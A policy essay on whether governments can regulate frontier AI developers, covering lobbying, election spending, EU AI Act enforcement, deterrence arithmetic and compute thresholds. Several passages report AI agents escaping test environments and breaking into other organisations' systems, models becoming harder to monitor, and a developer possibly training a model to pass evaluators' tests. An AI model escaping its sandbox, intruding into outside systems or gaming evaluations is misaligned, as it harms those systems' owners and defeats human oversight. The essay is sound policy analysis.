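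In September, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic supported giving independent watchdogs access to their work. House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that companies that wanted to slow down should simply do so. NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) quotes him as ruling out a moratorium on AI development because the United States would "lose our edge to China". On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board oversight committee. The accord is voluntary and commits OpenAI and Anthropic to little that they had not already offered. The White House later told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, but the deadline does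 not make that commitment enforceable.

Lobbying explains only part of this. The administration and the Speaker had their own reasons for avoiding binding rules, above all the race with China, and they kept to that position when prominent developers asked for more regulation. A company that wants no rules benefits from this position whether or not its lobbying influenced it.

### What the midterm money bought

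Both sides spent heavily on the congressional elections of November 2026, mostly through super PACs, which are political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First wants stricter rules, and its money comes partly from Anthropic and from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. NDTV Profit gives these figures:

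| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Two of Leading the Future's races were still too close to call when the figures appeared.

The win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats. Measuring the money's effect requires comparing the number of winners with the number expected to win without it, which is the sum of each candidate's chance of winning without the group's help. Suppose that 40 of its 48 candidates had a 95% chance without that help and the other eight had a 50% chance. On average, 42 would have won anyway, one more than actually did. These probabilities are invented, but they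 show that a record of 41 wins out of 48 is compatible with the money having had no effect.

Public First's record is also hard to interpret. If each of its 17 candidates had an even chance of winning, ten or more would win by luck nearly a third of the time. The Democrats also won in a landslide, taking at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, so a group's results depended partly on which party's candidates it had backed.

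Helping a candidate win also doesn't guarantee that candidate's vote. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal "guardrails". The donors may still have gained access to these politicians, which can help them delay or weaken a bill.

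Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in June. His defeat was probably Leading the Future's best-known success, but Public First spent almost twice as much on his behalf, so money alone cannot explain the result. The race may have mattered more as a warning to other legislators that if they tried to regulate AI, $8 million could be spent against them. But it also mobilised supporters of AI safety and cost Leading the Future donations. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, announced that he would not give again.

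Two other state legislators who had led the way on AI laws, Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, won seats in Congress with Public First's help. Voters were also becoming more wary of AI. Two-thirds of those in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear those voters more than the industry's money. Koonin predicted that support for restraining AI would not last. It has lasted so far, although people have had little chance to discover what they would lose under strict rules.

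Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, argued that an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate, which is a better argument than the one he based on the election results. Even if every Democrat in the new Senate supports a bill, it needs four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 members of the House. With every Democrat in favor, including 259 in the House, supporters would still need eleven Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Developers can therefore block a federal law with the support of 41 senators, or of the president and 34 senators. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks that 60 votes are probably achievable, but that a bill able to survive Trump's veto might be too weak to be very useful.

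Wiblin suggests that Congress could get around a veto by adding AI provisions to bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence budget, or by passing narrow measures that both parties like, such as tighter security for model weights. It could also question company staff under oath. Either side can add provisions to must-sign bills, as supporters of the moratorium on state AI laws tried to do in 2025.

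### Rules that suit the largest firms

Developers might also welcome a rule because it burdens their competitors. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. The FTC's chairman suspects AI firms of seeking rules that would keep rivals out. Critics as different as the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares have signed a statement accusing Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". On this view, the money behind Public First is meant to bring its donors a commercial advantage.

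Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, which attacks OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent calls for regulation, compares the two companies with the Chicago meatpackers of 1906. The large packers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to American meat. When Congress extended inspection in 1906, they fought mainly over who would pay for it, and the Treasury continued to pay. Their smaller competitors then had to meet the same requirements with fewer resources. The essay is openly partisan, but fixed costs do weigh most on small firms. Compliance that costs $10 million a year would take 2% of the revenue of a company that brings in $500 million, but half the revenue of one that brings in $20 million.

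Legislators can deal with much of this by exempting small developers. The June draft applied its main duties only above $500 million in revenue, and the FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Scott Franklin, one of the act's Republican sponsors, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the act concerns only a handful of companies. A challenger that reaches the compute threshold must already be spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, so it can probably afford an audit.

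Delay is a bigger problem than money for a start-up challenging larger rivals. Pethokoukis, in *America's AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*, warns that the government's informal security reviews can hold up a release with little explanation, and that a rich laboratory can survive the delay but a start-up offering open models cannot. Dean Ball, who helped to draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that a licensing body would concentrate too much power in one place and attract pressure from both the industry and its opponents.

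Developers could also capture regulation through the choice of auditor. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a self-regulatory body for AI like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, and *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) notes that Altman and Musk praised the idea. Companies would have a great deal of influence over such a body. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would instead have the government examine developers itself and, in the final phase, assign the private verifiers. Carson, who leads that group, also co-founded Public First, so the proposal comes from the side that Anthropic helps to fund, and it is stricter than the one that several of Anthropic's competitors praised. This is some evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic is simply paying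 for easy rules, though a strict rule can also suit a company that expects to meet it more cheaply than others.

Capture is a reason to distrust particular rules, but it is not evidence that governments cannot regulate. A developer that profits from a rule has little reason to evade it. The meatpackers' support for inspection made the law less fair to small firms and probably easier to enforce.

### Laws and research on different clocks

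Even a legislature that wants to regulate AI may act too late, because development appears to be speeding up. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study of Anthropic based on 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. People still direct the research. In informal polls and interviews, staff using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

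The estimate may be too high. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Anthropic also redacted parts of the study, and METR's researchers disagreed about some of it. Later that month, OpenAI published similar but less alarming evidence about its own research.

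Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican proposed in draft around the start of December, would not take effect until 18 months after passage. If the estimate is right and Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old pace, it would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in about 34 months, or between 27 and 50 months across METR's interval. Rules that describe today's models in detail could be obsolete by the time they take effect.

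Congress has rarely moved quickly. Obernolte and Trahan took only seven weeks to turn their draft into the FRONTIER Act, but then progress stalled. Eleven other bills from their package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process". Any bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

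Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, nevertheless argued that it was not too late. Writing in the newsletter Transformer on 20 November, they acknowledged that some people expect AI to be able to train its own successors as early as the summer of 2027, and that a federal law within a few months was unlikely, but they thought the states offered a better chance. Two days earlier, California had released a report commissioned by Newsom, which proposed letting the state cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to work with the legislature on the report's recommendations from January.

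The history of meatpacking regulation shows that a legislature can pass rules within weeks when voters are angry and a suitable bill is already moving through it. Senator Albert Beveridge introduced his inspection bill in May 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* had disgusted the public, and it became law on 30 June as part of an agriculture spending bill. Wiblin expects that another shocking incident could create a similar opportunity for AI legislation, and wants people to draft good bills beforehand. The plan's weakness is that it depends on an incident that frightens Congress but still leaves time to respond.

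The executive branch can act even faster. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and lifted the controls on 30 June after the company adjusted its safeguards. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* criticizes officials for seeming to make up the rules as they went along. Such speed depends on who holds office and what they want, and developers cannot plan around it.

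A statute can combine some of that speed with stable rules if it gives an agency powers that do not depend on the details of current technology. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that try to do this. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the regulator limit how fast a developer may increase its capabilities or the resources it puts into development. It would also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, so the government would have some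 means to act during the 18-month wait.

In *What if the timelines are correct?* (March 2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected powerful AI within a few years but worried about staking policy on that forecast, so he had favoured measures that would be useful whether it arrived soon or late. Incident reports, trained inspectors and emergency powers would be useful in either case. A fixed ceiling on capabilities may not be, because its value depends heavily on when the danger arrives. Incident reports and inspectors would also place little burden on developers, which makes them harder to lobby against, whereas a determined opponent has most reason to fight the emergency powers.

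## Can a government compel a developer that refuses to comply?

A developer that fails to stop a rule from passing may still ignore it. The European Union has a detailed procedure for dealing with such a developer if it has customers, staff or money within the EU's reach. The AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, direct power over companies that supply general-purpose AI models, the versatile models behind chatbots and agents. Those companies have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

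### From a letter to a market ban

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, prefers to start with talks. The Commission document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with companies "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough.

Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a developer that refuses to share information can expect a formal request for it and "shall supply the information requested". The request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the developer must supply and by when, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

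If documents do not settle the matter, the European Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A reluctant developer might then offer a slow or restricted version of the model, or watch the tests and train the model to pass them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the Commission prevent both. The Commission can demand the model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that run it, up to the full access that the developer's own employees have. It can also set a minimum connection speed and make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

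Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may then request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can demand measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. A developer might avoid those measures by refusing the evaluation, but it can be punished for refusing, and the Commission doesn't need such an evaluation to have the model restricted or withdrawn. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is preliminary evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

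The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore applies to any developer with a turnover above €500 million. The same maximum applies to a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to answer a request for information, so the Commission can fine a developer for refusing to answer questions about a model without proving that the model is dangerous. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but the Commission's text puts a failure to answer under the 3% maximum.

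Fines can take years to impose. The developer has at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings, and it can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, and a court case suspends it. A fine might therefore arrive long after the model is obsolete, while an urgent market ban can take effect before then.

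None of these powers lets the Commission seize a model by force. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can inspect a provider's premises when it investigates certain AI systems, meaning products built on models. To inspect a model, it relies on developers to grant access and punishes those that refuse. The leading American developers also keep most of their staff and computers in the United States, where European inspectors have no authority. The EU can make refusal expensive and keep a model off the European market, but it cannot make an American company stop training.

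### The first requests and the answers

The Commission first used these powers on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in their dealings with the EU. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which cannot be right if Borak had already reported them. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post about the requests that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. The Commission confirmed the requests to the press on 1 September, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

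The companies also had to reply to the letters, which were titled "Simple request for information", although sources disagree about this. The Commission's text of Article 91, which governs requests about models, obliges the developer to answer and does not distinguish between simple and formal requests. Article 101 provides the fine for failing to answer. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* notes that Virkkunen had said in advance that such requests would become mandatory in August. The rules differ when the AI Office investigates AI systems. Mondaq explains that a company may then ignore a simple request, although it can be fined for a misleading reply, and that the Office can make a more formal request by issuing a decision. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* applies this distinction to the letters that OpenAI and Anthropic received.

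TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data. The safety questions covered testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. The copyright questions went to the companies that came closest to passive refusal, having neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined the informal talks. According to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Virkkunen confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among the recipients.

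The companies answered, at least on safety, but the Commission was not satisfied. During the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In early November (October, according to Bloomberg's sources), the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

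In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A government can force a developer to disclose only what the developer knows, so it needs other sources for the rest. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes one such source, a confidential reporting channel that the AI Office has opened for whistleblowers.

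Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps before the end of 2026 or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The Commission has not yet announced a fine or a market ban for any developer of a general-purpose model. OpenAI and Anthropic both replied, so the first months of enforcement have shown how the procedure works with companies that cooperate at least formally, but not yet how it works against one that flatly refuses.

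The companies may also have a good legal defence. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The agents escaped during internal tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at all. According to Hardwareluxx, a Commission official said that it can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. People familiar with the planned proceedings told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the courts side with the companies, the Act will be weakest when a dangerous new ability first appears, before anyone has sold the model.

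The AI Office is also small, with 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety before the powers took effect. The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), but many of the strictest duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. Uuk describes an open letter from campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asking the EU to develop the ability to check those declarations, such as how much computing a developer has used. The signatories also want the Commission to follow up its requests with its full range of powers, including fines and removal from the market.

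### How large must the threat be?

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if it expects breaking it to cost more than it gains. Let G be the gain from breaking the rule, p the chance that the authority imposes a sanction, F the fine, and M what the company would lose if the authority shut it out of a market. The threat deters the company if

p(F + M) > G.

A hypothetical developer has a turnover of €60 billion and would gain €2 billion by skipping required safety tests and releasing its model early. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €1.8 billion. If the developer puts the chance of a sanction at 0.3, its expected fine is 0.3 × €1.8 billion = €0.54 billion, which is too small to deter it. Even if it were certain to be fined, the fine would not deter it, because €1.8 billion is less than the €2 billion gain.

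If the authority would also shut the company out of a market worth 20% of its turnover, the company stands to lose another €12 billion. This adds 0.3 × €12 billion = €3.6 billion to the expected cost, bringing it to €4.14 billion, more than twice the gain. With both sanctions, the expected cost exceeds the gain if the probability of being sanctioned is above about 14.5%.

This calculation flatters the market ban, because it treats lost turnover as lost profit. A company that stops serving European customers also stops paying for the computers that serve them. If it keeps €25 of every €100 in sales after such costs, a year outside the market costs it €3 billion instead of €12 billion. The results then depend on how long the ban lasts:

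| Sanction | Loss if imposed | Expected loss | Deters a €2 billion gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | €1.8 billion | €0.54 billion | No |
| Fine and one year's lost turnover | €13.8 billion | €4.14 billion | Yes |
| Fine and one year's lost profit | €4.8 billion | €1.44 billion | No |
| Fine and two years' lost profit | €7.8 billion | €2.34 billion | Yes |

At that profit margin, deterring the company would require an expected ban of more than about 20 months. A short suspension might not deter it, but could still be worth imposing to protect the public from the model.

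The formula also uses a single probability for both sanctions. Officials who would readily fine a company may hesitate to ban a product that European hospitals, businesses and programmers use every day. If the chance of the fine stays at 30% and the ban is less likely, the chance of the ban must still be above about 12%, even if all the lost turnover counts. The company may doubt the chance is that high if the authority has never banned a model.

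Pressure from abroad can lower the chances of both sanctions. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google in July 2026 for breaching the Digital Markets Act, a law on large online platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could bring similar threats. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which helped organise a letter urging the Commission to use its powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. This fits the formula, because early decisions shape the value of p that every developer uses later.

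Delay also reduces the cost of a fine. At an interest rate of 10%, a fine of €1.8 billion that a company expects to pay in four years costs it about €1.2 billion in today's money. But the formula leaves out other reasons to comply, including legal fees, claims for damages, and the customers and employees who might leave a company that breaks the law. It also leaves out the personal risk to managers, who may fear prosecution more than a fine that shareholders pay.

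The most serious omission is that G, the developer's gain, may be far more than €2 billion, or not a sum of money at all. A developer may believe that the first advanced AI will give it control of a whole economy, or that it must win to keep the technology from a worse rival. Raising fines will then achieve little, and the authority has to make the forbidden work physically difficult, by closing a data centre or cutting off its supply of chips, or arrest the people responsible.

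### Fines across a border

An authority also has to be able to collect the fines it imposes. Clearview AI, an American company, collected photographs of people's faces from the internet and built a search tool for the police. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. In 2023 the French authority added €5.2 million because the company had not shown that it was obeying the order to delete French residents' data. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that European data protection law did not apply to it.

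In the formula's terms, Clearview had almost no European market to lose, and the expected fine has to be multiplied by the chance of collecting it. If an authority has a 30% chance of imposing a €20 million fine and a 10% chance of collecting it, the expected cost is only €0.6 million. The Dutch authority responded by investigating whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable, which would matter to any director who wanted to travel to Europe.

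A single state's law in Clearview's own country changed the company's business in a way that several European governments together could not. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit under an Illinois law on biometric data by agreeing not to sell access to its database to most private companies in the United States.

Google, by contrast, earns a great deal in Europe and has offices there. In September, some weeks after the €890 million fine, it changed its search results to stop favouring its other services, etailment reports. The fine may not have been the only reason, but Google had a valuable EU business to protect. OpenAI and Anthropic are more like Google, since both sell to European customers. A developer that did all its business elsewhere, or gave its model away, would be closer to Clearview's position.

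China has fined firms that offer AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner. A firm needs permission to stay online in China, so the authorities can follow a small fine by shutting down its business there. The fines are good evidence that China can regulate the use of AI, but much weaker evidence that it would stop a leading laboratory from training a more capable model, because they concern how a finished product treats its users.

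### California's powers over its own developers

California can regulate OpenAI and Anthropic within its own borders because both are based there, but its penalties are small. Under SB 53, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as a large developer failing to report a critical incident or breaking its own published safety plan. If the developer in the earlier example faced only that penalty, with the same 0.3 chance of incurring it, the expected penalty would be at most $300,000 per violation. Treating a dollar as worth a euro, the developer would have to commit more than 6,600 violations before the expected penalties outweighed a gain of €2 billion.

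This matters less for many of the law's duties. A company saves little by not publishing a safety plan, so a modest penalty and bad publicity may be enough to make it publish one. But if a company discovers an alarming test result shortly before a valuable release, disclosing it could cost far more than $1 million.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the reasoning behind California's SB 53. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies gain the power to check what developers claim. California still has to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed safety plans must be and how officials should sort incident reports. These choices affect enforcement as much as the size of the penalty does. For example,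 a promise to run a named test before each release is easier to enforce than a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards", which a developer can hardly break.

Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The state will have to compete with developers for people who can do this work. One of the report's contributors has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, but another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

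The emergency shutdown orders and the cap on recursive self-improvement in Governor Newsom's report of 18 November 2026 would go well beyond requiring disclosure. An emergency order would avoid the main weakness of a fine, which is that the state has to wait while a company weighs the cost against the gains. It could also apply to development, whereas the EU's market restrictions apply only to supplying a model to Europe.

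California would still need others' cooperation to enforce an order against a company that refused to comply. The developers' head offices are in California, but some of their largest data centres are in Texas and Indiana. A Californian court could order a company's managers to stop a training run and punish them for contempt if they refused. To shut down a data centre in another state, it would probably need help from that state's courts or the data centre's owner. The federal government might oppose the order, as it has opposed state laws on AI.

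A cap on recursive self-improvement would be harder to enforce than a shutdown, because officials would have to measure how much of the research AI is doing, which they could not determine from electricity use. They could count the research tasks that AI completes without human help, or track how quickly models improve, but a developer could evade the cap by giving people nominal roles in automated work. METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic for its study, even with the company's cooperation. To inspect an unwilling developer, officials would need a legal right to similar access, as well as employees willing to report misleading records.

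### When testing is optional

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has some of the expertise that California and the EU are trying to build, but it tests models by agreement with their developers. Anthropic reportedly did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, such as a lack of time or testing by someone else. But the institute could not delay the model's release, compel Anthropic to provide the model, or fine the company for releasing it untested.

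Voluntary testing can still be useful. Developers get free help from skilled testers who may find faults their own staff missed, and the government learns about the models they submit. But developers choose which models to submit. They are most tempted to withhold a model when they expect an awkward result or when a rival is about to release something similar, which is also when an outside test is most valuable.

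The EU combines a voluntary code with compulsory duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed its code of practice for general-purpose models, while X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Soares reports that Meta has not signed any of it. Meta is still bound by the Act and must show in some other way that it meets the same duties. Its refusal gives the Commission a reason to question it, whereas in Britain nothing further happens when a developer refuses.

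### Coercion in the United States

The US federal government has no general law on advanced AI, but it has used stronger coercion against a frontier developer than the EU has so far. In June 2026, the month Claude Fable 5 launched, Anthropic suspended access to the model because of export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The Commerce Department kept the controls in place until Anthropic adjusted its safeguards.

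This is good evidence that a government can take a leading model off the market within weeks and get changes in return for letting it back. The department did not need to prove a breach of an AI law or wait for a fine to become final. But Anthropic complied, so the episode does not show what the department would have done if the company had openly refused. The department's leverage came from its power over exports, which would be of little use against a developer that let only its own staff in the United States use a dangerous model.

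Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had pressed the same company to let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When the company refused to drop these restrictions, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage or spy on military systems. The designation threatened Anthropic's business with defence contractors as well as with the Pentagon. President Trump also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

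Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures after finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a different statute while it considered the case. Neither ruling finally decided whether the government had acted lawfully.

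The dispute shows how much business a government can threaten to take from a developer without any new law. It could withdraw its own contracts and pressure the company's other customers to leave. But the Pentagon was trying to remove the developer's limits on how its models could be used, so its success would not have made them safer. A government that can compel developers may use that power for whatever its current leaders want, including gaining military advantage or punishing a critic. Developers who would accept safety inspections have reasonable grounds to resist officials who can act without stating a purpose or answering to a court.

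The courts that protect developers from such abuse can also delay a legitimate emergency order. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission act on preliminary evidence in urgent cases and decide the final penalty later. California could similarly let officials order an emergency shutdown that expires after a few days unless a judge extends it. A company would lose little if the officials were wrong, and the state would have time to examine the system before it ran again.

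## Can developers move the work abroad or hide it?

A shutdown order like the one California is considering works only if officials can find the system and the people who run it. A developer could try to escape such an order by training its models abroad or in secret, but how well either would work depends mostly on hardware.

### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for regulating AI through computing power, or "compute". Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but these are harder to control. Anyone can easily copy published data and algorithms, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a government can control what people think about and work on. Compute is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a building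 with heavy cooling and power lines. It is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and quantifiable, because an inspector can count the chips and look up how many operations each performs per second.

The chip supply chain also helps governments. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A government that wants to control new chips therefore has to watch only a few factories.

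Since 2024, the largest AI computing sites have grown and ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. Sastry and colleagues described AI supercomputers that drew up to dozens of megawatts. In November 2026 Epoch AI listed three sites above 800 megawatts, and it expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. The US government could learn a great deal about who trains large models by questioning these five American companies.

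Building a large site in a distant place doesn't hide it either. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images and other outside evidence that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power capacity for computing and chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. If a small research organisation can do this, an intelligence agency can probably do better.

Epoch AI mostly tracks data centres that will have at least 100 megawatts when complete. It says smaller ones are harder to find and may add up to a lot. Sastry and colleagues accepted that somebody could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, although nobody had yet shown this for an AI supercomputer.

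A developer might also hide a training run among other people's computing. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide, according to Epoch AI's best guess. A run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100s would occupy about 0.6% of the worldwide total for four weeks. Satellites cannot distinguish such a run from other computing, but the company that owns the chips knows who is renting them. Sastry and colleagues therefore suggested that governments require cloud companies to report large training runs, and that states keep an international register of AI chips.

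### How better methods wear down a threshold

Reporting rules need a number that separates large training runs from ordinary ones. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) gives the EU's threshold for models with "systemic risk" as 10^25 FLOP and the threshold in a 2023 US executive order as 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York use 10^26 FLOP in their own laws.

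The legal compute threshold stays fixed while researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, so he has reason to worry about the high end of that range.

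If a capability needs C₀ operations today and efficiency improves r times a year, after t years it needs

C(t) = C₀ / r^t.

The time until the requirement falls to C₁ is therefore t = log(C₀/C₁) / log r. For a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today:

| Efficiency gain per year | Years until it needs 10^25 FLOP | Years until it needs 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 |
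| 16 times | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 1.1 |

A thousand H100 chips can complete a run of 10^24 operations in about four weeks. They would draw a little over one megawatt, and the run would cost less than $2 million at an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip per hour. Many universities and mid-sized companies could afford that, and nobody would find it by satellite. Because the estimates vary so widely, a legislature that expects to have four years may have only one.

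The leading developers do not fall below the reporting threshold in the same way, because they use efficiency gains to train better models rather than to reduce compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that frontier training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year. Suppose a leader trains a model with 10^26 FLOP. At that rate, its next model a year later would take 5 × 10^26, well above the American threshold. If efficiency triples each year, a follower could then match the leader's first model with only 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP and would not have to report it.

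The follower has to wait longer to match each new frontier model while staying below the threshold. At the same rate of improvement, the compute needed to match the leader's second model falls below 10^26 after about a year and a half. For the third model, which originally needed 2.5 × 10^27, this takes nearly three years. If efficiency improves 16-fold a year, these waits shrink to seven months and 14 months. A fixed threshold can therefore give officials a useful head start on each new frontier model, but they cannot be sure how long it will last.

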